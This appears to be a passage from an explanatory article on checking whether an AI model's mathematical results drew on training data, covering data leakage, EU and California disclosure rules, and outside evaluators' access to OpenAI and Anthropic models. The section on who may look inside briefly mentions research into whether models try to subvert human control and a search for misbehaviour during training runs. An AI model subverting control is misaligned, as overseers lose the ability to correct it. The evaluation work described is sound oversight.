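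Later text is hard to keep out of training data. A library may date a 1950 reprint to 1890, and the reprint may have a modern introduction or footnotes that describe later events. A web page with an old date may contain later edits. Later knowledge can also enter through post-training, if the developers use a modern model to write example answers or score attempts. Even a correctly dated collection is biased, because librarians were more likely to preserve and scan the papers that turned out to matter. Researchers can test for leaks by asking the model about later events, but a model that can't answer questions about the First World War may still have been trained on a misdated physics textbook.

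The method can't directly test a claim about a leading commercial model. A developer could train a second version without the last year's data and see whether it solved the same problem. This would be expensive, and an outsider would still need to check the dates of the remaining text.

### What disclosure laws require

In the EU's template for training-data summaries, developers give the latest date of collection and the size of the data as a very broad range. For text, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens. Developers also name the large public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed data, users' data or text from other models, and describe how they handled copyright and illegal content. They list the web domains they took the most text from, up to the top 10% of the domains they crawled.

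Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required the developer of a generative AI system to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it, including their sources or owners, approximate size and types of data. The developer must say whether it bought or licensed the data and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. The summary must also give the period of collection and the dates on which the developer first used the datasets. Separate dates for each dataset would be useful in a dispute over a discovery, but the summary need not be that detailed.

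Neither law lets a reader find out whether a model was trained on a particular document, which would require searching the data. Suppose a mathematician posts a proof on her university's website in March, and the developer's summary lists the university's domain and a latest date of August. The crawler may have last visited in February, missed her page, or collected it and had a filter remove it. If the domain isn't listed, it may have been crawled but fallen outside the top 10%.

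### Who may look inside

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have had some of the access that such a search would need. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow assessors to receive training data, checkpoints and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs.

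Some outsiders may inspect training data, but for other purposes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. OpenAI has promised them "relevant training data" for that question. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including the model's attempts during training. An investigator would search those records for a research problem the model had practised, but METR is looking for misbehaviour.

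Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, but not the text on which the models were trained. Transluce's staff may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would matter for a disputed discovery, because an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

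Anthropic's arrangement is broader. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. This access might include some training data, but to settle a dispute like the Copenhagen one, METR would need permission to search users' transcripts and a reason to do so.

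Mathematicians have a separate channel to OpenAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI announced the group on 21 September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, when the company's internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. The group has nine members, including Martin Hairer and Nikhil Srivastava, who also worked on First Proof. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an advisory board, and they chose to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say publicly beyond the obvious confidentiality requirements.

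AGMAI's remit covers how companies present and release mathematical results and how they deal with mathematicians. It cannot make decisions at any company, and its first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of results at once. Its work does not include inspecting training data, but it could recommend that companies publish hashes of their checkpoints, or release prompts and full logs with every result. AGMAI has promised to post its recommendations on its website, where anyone can compare them with what the companies then do.
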